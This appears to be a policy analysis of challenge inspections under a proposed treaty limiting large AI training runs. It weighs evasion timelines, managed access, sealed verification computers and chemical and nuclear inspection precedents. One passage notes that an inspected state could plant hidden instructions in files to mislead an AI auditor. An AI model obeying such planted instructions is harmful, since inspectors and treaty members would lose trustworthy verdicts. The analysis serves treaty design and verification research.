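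B could therefore just about empty the warehouse in a day. Under MIRI's drafts, officials watching the exits would see the trucks. Under the chemical treaty, the trucks could leave before anyone had to record them, but the building would still have a 14-megawatt power supply and large cooling units, which B would struggle to explain in a furniture store.

The model itself is far easier to remove. An operator could send 200 gigabytes out of the building in 16 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, a speed that large data centers commonly exceed.

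| Evidence | How fast B could remove or falsify it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply and cooling equipment | Weeks | The site could run a large cluster |
| Servers and chips | About a day, with many workers and trucks | How much computing the site could do |
| Network cables | Hours to days | Whether the chips could train one model together |
| The program now running | Minutes | Current use |
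| Saved copies of a model | Seconds to minutes | Past training, if inspectors find one |
| The site's own logs | Minutes | Past use, if they are genuine |
| The utility's electricity records | Depends on B's hold over the utility | When the chips were busy |
| Fingerprints already sent to inspectors | B cannot change them | Past use, at declared sites with taps |

A visit can prove much more about a site's capabilities than about its past use. Someone who worked there may remember the training run, and B cannot delete that memory, but it can send the person away during the visit.

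Notice also gives B time to finish a training run. The table below shows how much of a 10^24 FLOP run different sites could complete between the first warning and the inspectors' entry. It compares the 24 hours in MIRI's drafts with the 120 hours B could take under the chemical treaty if given the minimum notice.

| H100s at the site | Time for the whole run | Share completed in 24 hours | Share completed in 120 hours |
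|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 3.5 percent | 17 percent |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 35 percent | All of it, with two days to spare |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | All of it | All of it |

Even with only 24 hours' notice, the warehouse could complete a run that was already two-thirds done. The full delay would be longer, because state A needs time to become suspicious and the council needs time to deliberate. Inspectors have a much better chance of interrupting a month-long run on 1,000 chips, but satellites would probably miss a site that small.

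Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, writes in War on the Rocks that a system that detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". The information still has some value. It cannot undo the run that caused the suspicion, but a government that has cheated once may cheat again with the same chips, and inspectors who find them can seal or remove them if the treaty allows it.

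### What B would want to hide

B has a lot to lose from an inspection even if it has kept to the treaty. If an inspector could copy a model's numbers, known as its weights, a rival could use the model without paying to develop it. The rival could also learn how to build the next model from the training program and the logs of failed experiments. A commercial data center may also hold the medical records, legal files and private conversations of thousands of customers who have nothing to do with the dispute. The same building may be used for military work, in which case even its existence could be a secret.

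Managed access would have to hide these secrets without hiding the facts that inspectors need. The chemical treaty lets the inspected state cover equipment and log off computers, and most of that is acceptable for a chip count. B could turn off the screens, cover whiteboards, keep the inspectors' phones outside and supply a camera whose pictures both sides review before they leave the site. B should not be allowed to cover chips, serial numbers or network connections.

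Serial numbers can be sensitive too. If China had bought Nvidia chips through smugglers, the numbers would help Washington trace the sellers. The treaty's staff could compare the numbers with sales records and tell the members only how many chips were undeclared.

Inspectors would need to take more care with a military hall inside a larger data center. They might count its racks from the doorway and measure the power and network cables where they enter the room. They could also inspect a few rooms chosen at random, but that works badly under MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, because three eight-chip servers exceed the limit and fit in a single rack. Any locked room with a strong power supply could therefore hide a violation. A very low limit makes the rule simple, but it leaves B hardly any space that it can credibly keep closed.

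To let inspectors check how the computers are used, B would have to leave them on. Inspectors could rely on the sealed computers in Cankaya's design instead of looking at the screen. There are at least three sets, one trusted by B, one by the inspectors and one by a third party, and all receive the same data. A result leaves the room only if the sets agree, and inspectors learn little more from it than whether the sampled work was permitted. Nuclear experts have built devices on the same principle. One, called CIVET, measures the radiation from a warhead but shows inspectors only a pass or a fail, because the full measurement could reveal the weapon's design.

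Cankaya notes that experts in the nuclear field have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states would both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. His design tries to avoid this problem by having each side trust its own computers and letting both inspect the simple parts that connect them, such as glass fibers that split a beam of light.

### Daley's feedback loop

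Daley doubts that better equipment will resolve the conflict between checking and secrecy. To find out whether a training run stayed below a limit, a monitor may want to know how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and what data pass between them. Those facts also show which facilities support national security and how a company organizes its most valuable work. State A therefore learns more of state B's secrets as it checks more thoroughly, and if B restricts access to protect them, A is less sure that the run stayed below the limit.

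He compares missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, so satellites can count them. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector has to go inside a legitimate business to find out which. AI data centers fall between the two because they are as easy to spot as silos, but their use is as ambiguous as a fermenter's.

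The conflict can then escalate, so that better monitoring makes an agreement less likely. B fears what A might learn and restricts the data. A develops better analysis to compensate, perhaps with AI. B now has to assume that A can extract more from every record, including records it handed over years ago, and restricts access further. Meanwhile, opponents of the agreement in A's capital point to the remaining doubt and demand stricter checks, which alarm B even more.

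Daley proposes a remedy he calls "filterability". The monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and B should be able to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He thinks this has not been proven to work against a hostile state.

Researchers on privacy-preserving verification reply, in effect, that they are building such a filter. In Cankaya's design, the inspectors hold only fingerprints and short verdicts, and B sees every message that leaves the sealed room. Some information could still leak, because a dishonest device could send one bit, a yes or a no, by deliberately producing an error. The two sides would have to agree on how many errors to tolerate before they investigate. They would also need a procedure for telling cheating from a hardware fault, because a mismatched fingerprint looks the same in both cases.

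If the design works, it answers much of Daley's argument for declared sites, because B could allow a thorough check without showing anyone its weights. It would not settle how much remaining doubt is acceptable, which Daley regards as a political decision that no cryptographic protocol can make. A could also still combine the verdicts with satellite images and hiring data.

His argument is weaker for a simple chip count. Inspectors can count the chips in a warehouse and learn something about B's capacity without learning anything about its weights or customers. The loop becomes a serious problem when the treaty requires inspectors to know what the chips compute. Negotiators who worry about secrets therefore have a second reason to define a violation in terms of hardware.

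### Who would do the inspecting?

The choice also affects whom the treaty organization has to hire. Data center technicians are plentiful and can count servers and trace cables. Checking a training run requires engineers who know how such runs work and how someone might fake one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that AI companies pay these engineers several times an international inspector's salary.

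Cost alone should not be an obstacle. Fifty specialists paid $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year, about the price of 1,000 H100s when the chip was new. But governments would have to accept salaries far above those of other international officials. They might also have to drop the limits on how long inspectors can serve. Inspectors at the chemical weapons organization must leave after seven years, a rule that Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise.

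For AI, such a limit would also create a security problem. After seven years of examining training runs around the world, an engineer would need a new job, most likely with a competitor of the companies she had inspected. State B could require a waiting period before she joined one, but fewer engineers would then apply, because their knowledge goes out of date within a year or two. B might prefer inspectors who never see the code.

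AI systems could do some of this work. Cankaya describes an experiment in which Hausenloy and Li had Anthropic's model Claude judge, from measurements such as power use, memory and temperature, whether chips were training a model or running one. In another design, an AI auditor reads private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Unlike a human inspector, the auditor would have no career to consider and could stay in the sealed room. But B could hide instructions in the files to mislead it, and a Chinese government would be unlikely to accept the verdict of an American company's model unless it could check that verdict with its own model.

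## How has the right worked in practice?

There is no public record of any member requesting a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that none had done so by July 2025. FDD's *Countering Iran’s Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (2026), a memo from a hawkish Washington think tank, described the right as unused in February 2026. Sudan's army has been under suspicion since 2025, but by November 2026 other governments had formally asked Sudan only for clarification. By contrast, the OPCW had carried out about 6,600 routine inspections by October 2017.

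The OPCW still trains for challenge inspections. In May 2025, 13 inspectors practiced in Slovakia with real toxic agents. Many members are less prepared. At the end of that month, 51 of the 193 had not named the airport or other point of entry where a team would land, and 107 had sent no information about radio frequencies the team could use. Paperwork could delay the first inspection by a day or more, though the procedure sets its deadlines in hours.

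### Accusations against Iran

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even when it suspected a violation. In 2000 the United States said publicly that Iran was still making chemical weapons and held several thousand tonnes of agent. Since 2018 the State Department has formally found Iran in breach of the convention, but the United States has never asked for an inspection to settle the matter.

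At the OPCW in July 2025, the United States (2025) again accused Iran of continuing non-compliance, and Iran (2025) answered that hundreds of OPCW inspections had confirmed that its activities were peaceful. Those inspections covered sites that Iran had declared, so they are weak evidence about a program it is accused of hiding. A challenge inspection could have addressed the accusation directly.

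Israel had bombed one of the suspected sites, the Shahid Meisami complex, a month earlier, saying that scientists there were turning drugs related to fentanyl into weapons. The United States had the right to request an inspection, but Israel did not, because it has signed the convention without ratifying it. The FDD memo proposes that Washington campaign to suspend Iran's rights at the OPCW, block its chemical imports and, if necessary, carry out or support more strikes. It does not recommend requesting a challenge inspection, and it predicts that Iran would refuse access to any OPCW investigation.

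### Syria before the missiles

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus, to avert American air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and gave them up for destruction, but chemical attacks continued. On April 7, 2018, a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on a residential building in Douma and killed about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites, 76 of them at the Barzah research center outside Damascus.

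Greengarden, then a law student, argues in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the governments that launched missiles at Syria should have requested a challenge inspection instead. Since they could target particular buildings, they could also have told inspectors which buildings to visit. They would not have needed to reveal secret intelligence, because Syrians had posted thousands of videos of attacks and their victims. Greengarden counts 12 members of the Executive Council that had condemned Syria and backed the strikes. The United States, as the requesting state, could not have taken part in the decision, but the other 11 could have prevented the Council from blocking the inspection, since ten members were enough to do so.

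Barzah was an awkward example for this argument because OPCW inspectors had visited it twice in 2017, under a special Council decision, and found nothing that broke the convention. Greengarden replies that Syria had plenty of time to prepare. Syria learned of the first visit on January 19, postponed it on security grounds and let the team in on February 25, and the inspectors still did not see every area. Twelve hours' notice would have made it harder to clear the buildings. But a cylinder of chlorine in a laboratory is legal unless someone intends it as a weapon, so even a surprise visit might have proved little.

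An inspection would also have been slow compared with the crisis. Suppose Washington had filed its request on April 8 and the team had reached Damascus two days later. If Syria had used the full 108 hours the treaty allows before access, the inspectors would have entered on April 14 or 15, about when the missiles landed. The three governments also wanted to punish one attack and deter the next, which an inspection could not do by itself. Greengarden's argument is more convincing for the four years before Douma, when governments suspected hidden stocks and had time to request an inspection.

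### The bodies created for Syria

The OPCW and the UN Security Council instead created new bodies as problems arose. A former OPCW head notes in the foreword to Trapp and Tang (2021), *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance*, that the treaty's drafters had not specifically foreseen them.

| Body | Created | Its question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration Assessment Team | 2014 | Did Syria declare everything? | 7 of 26 open issues resolved by September 2026 |
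| Fact-Finding Mission | 2014 | Did someone use chemical weapons? | Examined more than 100 reported incidents by 2018 |
| Joint Investigative Mechanism, with the UN | 2015 | Who used them? | Blamed the government for four attacks and Islamic State for two |
| Investigation and Identification Team | 2018 | Who used them? | Five reports on seven cases by January 2026 |

These bodies named Syria's government as the perpetrator of several attacks, which a challenge inspection of a storage site might never have done. After Russia vetoed an extension of the joint mechanism in 2017, OPCW members voted to set up their own team. But the bodies still needed Syria's cooperation to enter a site. Masterson reports in *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use* that the Council decided in July 2020 on inspections at two places linked to attacks in 2017, and that Syria had given no access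 by February 2021. The members suspended some of Syria's rights in April 2021.

Inspectors gained access in Syria only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported that in May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several undeclared locations. Syria had declared 26 locations in 2013, and the OPCW suspects about 100 more. The Council restored the new government's voting rights in July, according to Hiru News' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 unfilled bombs, but 19 questions about Syria's original declaration remain open, according to Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy*.

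The suspicions about hidden sites were therefore correct, and negotiators had designed the challenge inspection for such sites. It is less certain that a request would have exposed the weapons, because Assad could have moved them or refused to let inspectors in.

### Why nobody asks

A government that wants an inspection may have to reveal how it learned about the site. This could explain American caution over Iran, where the accusations rest largely on intelligence. It explains much less about Syria, where the videos were public, or Sudan. In September 2026, The New York Times and The Washington Post described photographs, videos and messages that showed Sudan's army building and testing chlorine bombs. Two months later the OPCW's head, Sabrina Dallafior, said her staff had still received no detailed information and urged members to share evidence, in confidence if they wished, according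 to The National's *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks* (2026). Any member could have attached the newspapers' material to an inspection request.

Governments also worry that inspectors will find nothing and appear to clear a guilty state. Iran's use of its routine inspections shows this worry is reasonable. Three governments bombed Barzah despite the clean visits there, but Syria's defenders could cite those visits in its defense. Greengarden points out that the treaty sets no limit on requests, so a state that doubts a clean result can ask again. In practice, a second request would be harder to justify.

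The accused state could retaliate by demanding to inspect a sensitive site of its accuser. Greengarden suggests that several states make the request together, and he expects the Council to stop a baseless counter-request. It is doubtful that the Council would. Stopping a request takes 31 of its 41 votes, a threshold that protects justified requests from the target's allies but also makes baseless ones hard to stop. When the Council gave Syria 90 days to make a full disclosure in July 2020, 29 members voted in favor, two fewer than it would have needed to stop a Syrian counter-request.

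A retaliatory inspection would be a nuisance for a well-prepared government but probably not a disaster. Britain held trial inspections at its own government facilities, and a British official concluded from them that no building was too sensitive for some form of access, provided the hosts prepared carefully (Tucker 2002, *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). At least seven other countries, including the United States, India and Pakistan, had also held trials by 2002.

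A powerful ally can protect an accused state from the consequences of an inspection more easily than from the inspection itself. Russia and China vetoed UN sanctions on Syria over chlorine attacks, but neither has a veto at the OPCW. Together with Iran, they have argued that a state must exhaust all consultations before it requests an inspection, but the European Union rejects this reading. The prospect of a Security Council veto still matters to a government deciding whether to request an inspection, because the request may not seem worth the trouble if the Council will not act on the findings.

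More of the cases fit the explanation that members had quieter options. A member can ask for clarification, invite OPCW experts to take samples on its own territory, or press the accused state to investigate itself. Britain invited the experts in 2018 after Russian operatives used a nerve agent in Salisbury. They could work without Russia's permission, but they did not see any Russian laboratories.

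Sudan's case shows how long the quiet route can take. In 2025, the United States determined that Sudan's army had used chemical weapons the year before, and imposed sanctions. In March 2026, it asked Sudan to declare its munitions and production sites and to work with the OPCW (*Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)*, 2026). A Sudanese committee reported in July that it had found no evidence. Washington replied that domestic inquiries were no substitute for independent verification and called for unhindered access, while Sudan complained that the Americans had ignored its offer to let them investigate (Flatoff, *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*, 2026). In November, the United Kingdom again asked Sudan to complete a credible national investigation (*Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). Only OPCW members can start an investigation, not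 the organization itself (OPCW, 2025).

The FDD memo suggests another reason why members have not pushed for a mission to Russia, which is that they fear an open refusal would show everyone how little the OPCW can do. The same fear could explain the silence over Iran and Syria. Governments rarely publish their reasons for not acting, so these explanations remain inferences. Only two of them, quiet alternatives and expected refusal, fit every case here.

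### Could an unused right still deter?

The right to a challenge inspection can matter even if no one uses it. In 2002, John Bolton, then the US official in charge of arms control, described challenge inspections as both a deterrent to would-be violators and a way to find facts. On this view, the chance that an inspector might arrive on short notice kept some governments from building a secret plant.

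Israel's behavior gives the argument some support. The FDD memo lists possible challenge inspections of sensitive nuclear facilities among Israel's reasons for not ratifying the convention. At least one government has therefore taken the unused right seriously, although this concern helped keep Israel out of the treaty.

Masterson, however, suggests that Assad may have felt safe keeping and using chemical weapons in Syria because no one had ever requested a challenge inspection. Bertha (2021) argues in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* that each year of disuse raises the expectations and media attention that the first request will attract. A government would then want an even stronger case before making it.

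The number of requests cannot show whether the right deters violations, because there would be none if potential violators feared inspections and also none if potential accusers were afraid to ask for them. Records from inside a secret program would be much better evidence. The inspectors in Syria found documents as well as weapons in 2026. If the documents show that officials split up stocks or abandoned a site because they feared a challenge inspection, the right had some effect. If officials planned only for routine visits and air strikes, it probably had little. Either way, Syria would be a biased sample, since a government that the treaty deterred has no secret program to discover.

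A first request would be another test. If other suspected states then hurried to correct their declarations, that would suggest the threat had been weak before and had become credible.

### North Korea refuses in 1993

The IAEA's special inspection has a slightly longer record. Romania invited one in 1992 to clear up questions about secret plutonium work by the regime its revolution had overthrown. North Korea was the first government to receive a request it did not want.

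In May 1992 North Korea told the IAEA it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. The inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times, so it had probably separated more. American satellite images showed two places at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that looked like hidden stores of waste, which could reveal how much plutonium North Korea had really made. On February 9, 1993, IAEA Director General Hans Blix requested a special inspection of both. North Korea said they were military sites and refused.

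The United States let the IAEA show American satellite images to the Board of Governors in a closed session. On February 25 the Board called on North Korea to cooperate within a month. On March 12 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on April 1 the Board referred the case to the Security Council. The Council's resolution in May only called on North Korea to comply, and China abstained. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it was to take effect.

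Under an October 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for two power reactors. The deal delayed full inspection until much of the construction was finished, but it collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, and the IAEA never got the access Blix had requested.

In this case the accuser shared its secret evidence and the Board accepted it, which removed the two obstacles that most worry chemical weapons experts. Inspectors were still denied access. The request was still useful, because it forced the dispute into the open and led to a freeze that lasted about eight years.

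### Iraq obstructs the Security Council

Inspectors in Iraq had far more authority. The Security Council's order of April 1991 covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and let inspectors go anywhere. Sanctions on Iraqi oil exports would stay in place until Iraq complied, and American forces remained in the region.

Iraq began to obstruct the inspections within weeks. On June 28, 1991, Iraqi guards kept inspectors outside a military site near Fallujah while trucks left through another exit. The inspectors followed and photographed the trucks, which carried equipment for enriching uranium, and the guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment program in July. In September, soldiers held another team in a Baghdad parking lot for four days because it would not hand back documents on the nuclear program. In July 1992, inspectors waited outside the Agriculture Ministry for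 17 days and then left. Iraq later let in a different team, which found nothing important, and no one could tell whether officials had moved the files.

Even so, by 1998 the inspectors had supervised the destruction of hundreds of tonnes of chemical agents and most of the equipment for making more. The inspections also gave Iraq a real grievance. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used them to eavesdrop on Iraq's military.

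The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq let them return in November 2002 under threat of war. They found no active weapons programs, but the United States invaded in March 2003. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. Obstruction is poor proof of guilt, because Iraq obstructed inspectors both when it was hiding a real program in 1991 and years after it had destroyed its chemical weapons.

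### Iran shuts out inspectors after the strikes

Iran's current dispute with the IAEA mostly concerns declared sites, where access should be routine. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear plants, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo that September on steps to resume inspections. By late October inspectors were back in the country but could not enter the bombed plants at Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow (Massoud, 2025, *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran*).

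Iran gave security as its reason and accused the agency of helping its attackers, an accusation IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi rejected. JNS's *IAEA* reports that Iran called normal safeguards legally untenable and impracticable in a letter of February 2, 2026. By then it had allowed at least one visit to every undamaged facility except a power plant under construction. Another war began on February 28, and attacks hit nuclear sites again.

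Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but no other facility. That month the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In a November report, the agency asked Iran to consider "incremental steps" toward the inspectors' return, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

The agency last estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade, at 440.9 kilograms on June 13, 2025. It cannot determine where that material is now. It has also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the attacks began first, and Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know the plant's exact location.

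Bombed buildings can be dangerous to enter, and the lack of access is not evidence that Iran has diverted the uranium. But Iran's complaint reflects a problem for any treaty, because a government whose declared sites have just been bombed will be reluctant to tell inspectors where it has put what survived, even if it trusts them.

### Four Americans near Minsk

Inspections without a right of refusal have worked between rivals. In August 1986 the Soviet Union's top general, Sergei Akhromeyev, came to the Stockholm talks and accepted on-site inspection of military exercises, which Moscow had long treated as licensed spying. On August 28, 1987, four American officers arrived to inspect a Soviet exercise near Minsk. They watched it for two days and found that it matched what Moscow had announced. Soviet officers inspected exercises in NATO countries later that year.

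The inspections soon became routine. Both alliances requested them and expected to be inspected in turn, so a request did not have to start a crisis. The inspections were also easy to accept, because visitors saw tanks in fields, the most sensitive places were off limits, and a yearly quota kept the burden small. But the main reason they worked was that Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West. The wording of the agreement helped, but a Soviet government that wanted to keep the Americans out could have done so.

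### Three inspections or seven

In the test-ban talks a quarter of a century earlier, the two powers failed to agree on a yearly quota of inspections. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered President Kennedy two or three a year. He believed an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said two to four would be enough, but Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten. Khrushchev had already persuaded his colleagues to accept inspections and felt tricked when the Americans asked for more. The United States, which had wanted about 20 a few years before, came down to seven but would go no lower.

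The gap mattered for the chance of catching a cheater. Suppose that seismologists could not explain 50 tremors in a year, that five of them were secret tests, and that inspectors chose among the 50 at random. The chance of visiting at least one test would be:

Three inspections: 1 − (45 × 44 × 43)/(50 × 49 × 48) ≈ 28 percent

Seven inspections: about 55 percent

Neither government calculated its figure this way. Better seismology helped bring the American number down, but Kennedy also had to consider how few inspections the Senate would accept. Khrushchev considered how many foreigners his generals would tolerate. The two sides had not agreed on how large an area each inspection could cover, which would have affected the odds as much as the number of inspections did.

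### How far the record applies to AI

The chemical treaty's record suggests that requests under an AI treaty would be rare. If requests arrive at random at a constant average rate, 29 years without one are consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true rate of up to 3/29 a year, or about one a decade. MIRI's drafts would allow 20 a year in each country. But the estimate assumes that an AI treaty would resemble the chemical one, and the 29 years are not independent, because the same few governments made the same choice each year and each had precedent as a reason to repeat it.

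Some of their reasons would be weaker for AI. Chlorine has thousands of lawful uses, so finding it proves little. If a treaty bans undeclared clusters of chips, a technician could establish a violation by counting 10,000 H100s in a furniture warehouse, so accusers would have less reason to fear an ambiguous result. But fear of retaliation could be stronger, because the United States and China both have many data centers they would not want a rival to enter.

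Delay would also do more harm at the warehouse than at Yongbyon. The waste there would have remained informative for decades, so inspectors could have learned a lot from it even after a year of argument. The warehouse could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in under three days, and its operators could copy the model out in seconds. Inspectors who waited 17 days, as inspectors did at the Agriculture Ministry in Baghdad, might still find the chips but would be far too late to stop the run.

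Past cases provide the least evidence about the two countries that matter most. North Korea, Iraq and Iran all faced stronger opponents, and none had a veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union had a veto and let American officers in, but they came to watch an exercise it had already announced. None of these cases involved a great power opening a secret site to its main rival while the two were competing over what was inside.

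## What happens when a government refuses?

A government can usually keep inspectors out of a building without openly refusing them. It can ask for more time, open some rooms and lock others, or object to members of the inspection team. It has good reason to prefer these methods, because an open refusal plainly breaches the treaty, while a request for two more days may not. Other treaty members can't do much about a refusal until they agree that one has happened.

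### Refusing without saying no

A fire, a storm or fighting nearby can legitimately keep inspectors away for days, and they can usually confirm the reason from outside. But the warehouse's servers could be on trucks within about 21 hours, and its chips need only 2.9 days to complete a banned run from scratch, so a three-day delay gives B nearly all the benefit of a refusal. An AI treaty could treat a missed deadline as a refusal unless the inspectors themselves confirm that they could not have entered safely. Officials would watch the exits during any delay.

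Partial access is harder to classify as a refusal, because managed access permits some limits. The chemical treaty requires a government that limits access to answer the suspicion by other means, and inspectors could apply the same test here. Suppose B opens 18 of the warehouse's 20 rooms and locks the other two, whose cables can together carry 2 megawatts. At the site's average of 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, those two rooms could run about 1,400 H100s. If B lets the team measure the power flowing into them and photograph the racks from the doorway, it has limited access rather than refused it. If B offers nothing, it has refused to account for up to about 1,400 chips, and the inspectors should report that instead of writing that they saw 90 percent of the building.

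A government that objects to every inspector on the list is refusing the inspection, though an objection to a single inspector may be sincere. Drafters could set a default so that the council doesn't have to argue about motives. For example, if B has not accepted a team within twelve hours, the treaty's staff could send a team chosen from the inspectors B approved when it joined.

### From the locked gate to the Security Council

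If a government turns inspectors away, they can easily prove the refusal by photographing the gate and reporting that nobody opened it. But outsiders may never be able to determine whether the government trained a banned model. A treaty therefore works better if it allows penalties for the refusal alone.

In Syria, the chemical weapons organization's investigators could report reasonable grounds to believe that the government had used chemical weapons, but they had no authority to find that Syria had broken the convention, as Trapp and Tang point out. Only the member governments could decide that, and they suspended some of Syria's rights 286 days after the Executive Council issued its demands in July 2020. In that time, the warehouse could complete almost a hundred training runs of 10^24 FLOP each.

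Syria lost its vote, its right to stand for the Council and its right to hold office in the organization. The decision passed by 85 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, and no single government could have blocked it. The members had never used this power before, and using it did not get the inspectors in. Trapp and Tang describe such penalties as limited in scope and impact. They still favor firm collective action, partly because it makes members less likely to seek their own solutions.

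Individual governments can also respond without waiting for the organization. State A may take unfriendly steps that were already lawful, such as expelling diplomats or ending chip sales that no agreement obliges it to continue. It may also take countermeasures, that is, break one of its own obligations to B to push B back into compliance. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the usual conditions in 2001. A must first call on B to comply and offer to negotiate, though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. Its response must be proportionate, must not involve force, and must end when B lets the inspectors in.

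Lawyers disagree about whether a state may join in the response to an unlawful refusal that did not injure it. An AI treaty could settle the point by stating that such a refusal injures every member.

The members can then refer the case to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action, so the outcome depends on who B is. Even if the Council has promised in advance to act, a member can still veto the measures later. In September 2013 the Council decided that it would impose Chapter VII measures if Syria failed to comply, but Russia and China vetoed sanctions in 2017. After a veto, the UN General Assembly can recommend collective measures under a 1950 resolution known as Uniting for Peace, but it can't oblige anyone to carry them out.

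State A can also stop meeting its own obligations. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party can suspend or end a two-party treaty if the other side violates a provision essential to its purpose. In a larger treaty, one member can suspend its own obligations if such a breach radically changes every member's position. Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example, and a ban on large training runs would probably qualify too.

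Leaving the treaty is a poor remedy for a state that wants the ban. The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 because Russia was violating it. The withdrawal let the United States build the missiles the treaty had banned, but it also released Russia from the ban. If A left an AI treaty over one warehouse, both states could legally train models of any size at any site.

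Scher and colleagues try to make it harder for states to withdraw from the agreement in MIRI's November draft. A state must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and in that time must give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. But a government that won't let inspectors into one warehouse is unlikely to give up or disable all its large clusters before it withdraws.

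### When does refusal count as evidence?

Even if none of these steps gets inspectors into the site, state A learns something from the refusal. How much depends on how often an innocent government would also have refused.

Suppose A's other evidence gives a 10 percent chance that B is cheating, and that a cheating government refuses 90 percent of the time. In 1,000 such cases, 100 governments are cheating and 90 of those refuse. The other 900 are innocent. If innocent governments refuse 30 percent of the time, they add 270 refusals. The chance that a government that refuses is cheating is then:

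(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 90/360 = 25 percent

If innocent governments refuse only 5 percent of the time, they add just 45 refusals:

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 90/135 ≈ 67 percent

B has done the same thing in both cases, but A should still think B is probably innocent in the first and should think B is probably cheating in the second.

Negotiators can reduce how often innocent governments refuse inspections. These governments refuse mainly to protect their secrets, so safeguards such as sealed computers and jointly reviewed photographs give them fewer reasons to keep inspectors out. A refusal is then stronger evidence of a violation. Governments are more likely to trust the safeguards if they have seen them work, for instance in trial inspections at their own sites.

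If refusal became damning, more cheating governments would admit inspectors and try to hide the evidence. Suppose cheating governments refused only 45 percent of the time and innocent governments still refused 5 percent of the time. A refusal would then raise the estimated chance that a government was cheating to 50 percent instead of 67. But 55 of the 100 cheating governments would have let inspectors into the building, where 10,000 chips are hard to hide.

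A government can also make its refusals uninformative by refusing every request, whatever the building contains. A refusal then leaves A's estimate at 10 percent. Several governments might adopt this policy on grounds of sovereignty, and refusals by those with nothing to hide would make the others' refusals less suspicious. A treaty duty to admit inspectors makes the policy harder to sustain, because each refusal is a new breach of the treaty.

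The percentages here are illustrative. Too few governments have refused an inspection to measure the rates, and Iraq obstructed inspectors both when it had weapons to hide and when it had none. The 10 percent starting point is also a judgment. If the starting chance were one in six, the two results would be about 38 and 78 percent.

International judges have been cautious about drawing conclusions from a refusal. In 1946, mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania, damaged two British destroyers and killed more than 40 sailors. When the case reached the International Court of Justice, Britain cited secrecy and withheld naval orders that the court had asked for, and the judges declined to draw any conclusion from that. They did let Britain rely on indirect evidence against Albania, because Albania alone controlled the coast where the proof would have been. State A could make the same argument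 about a warehouse that only B can enter, but it would need evidence besides B's refusal to allow an inspection.

### Making benefits depend on access

Governments that can't compel access can penalize refusal. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has had a policy for countries that block American checks on where exported goods end up. After 60 days, it can put the company concerned on a warning list, and after 60 more, it can cut the company off from most American exports. By the end of that year, China had allowed enough checks for about two dozen companies to come off the warning list. Aid can also help secure access. In 1999, American inspectors entered a suspected nuclear site in North Korea after Washington provided food, and found empty tunnels.

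An AI treaty could attach the same condition to several things that B wants.

| What B would lose | Who could withhold it | How soon B would feel it | Whom it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | Countries that make chips or chipmaking equipment | Months to years | States that make their own chips or cannot buy any now |
| Rented computing power | Countries that host data centers | Hours | States with enough chips at home |
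| Permission to run declared chips | The treaty organization, through licenses built into the chips | When the current license expires | Chips without such a lock |
| Inspections in state A | State A | At once | States with no interest in inspecting A |

Cutting off chip supply is the best-known lever because so few companies can provide a substitute. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and three companies dominate the memory market. But the chips already in the warehouse would keep running after a cutoff. MIRI's team expects B's stock to shrink as chips wear out and become obsolete, but that would be far too slow to stop a banned run. Cutting off rented computing works within hours but doesn't affect chips that B owns.

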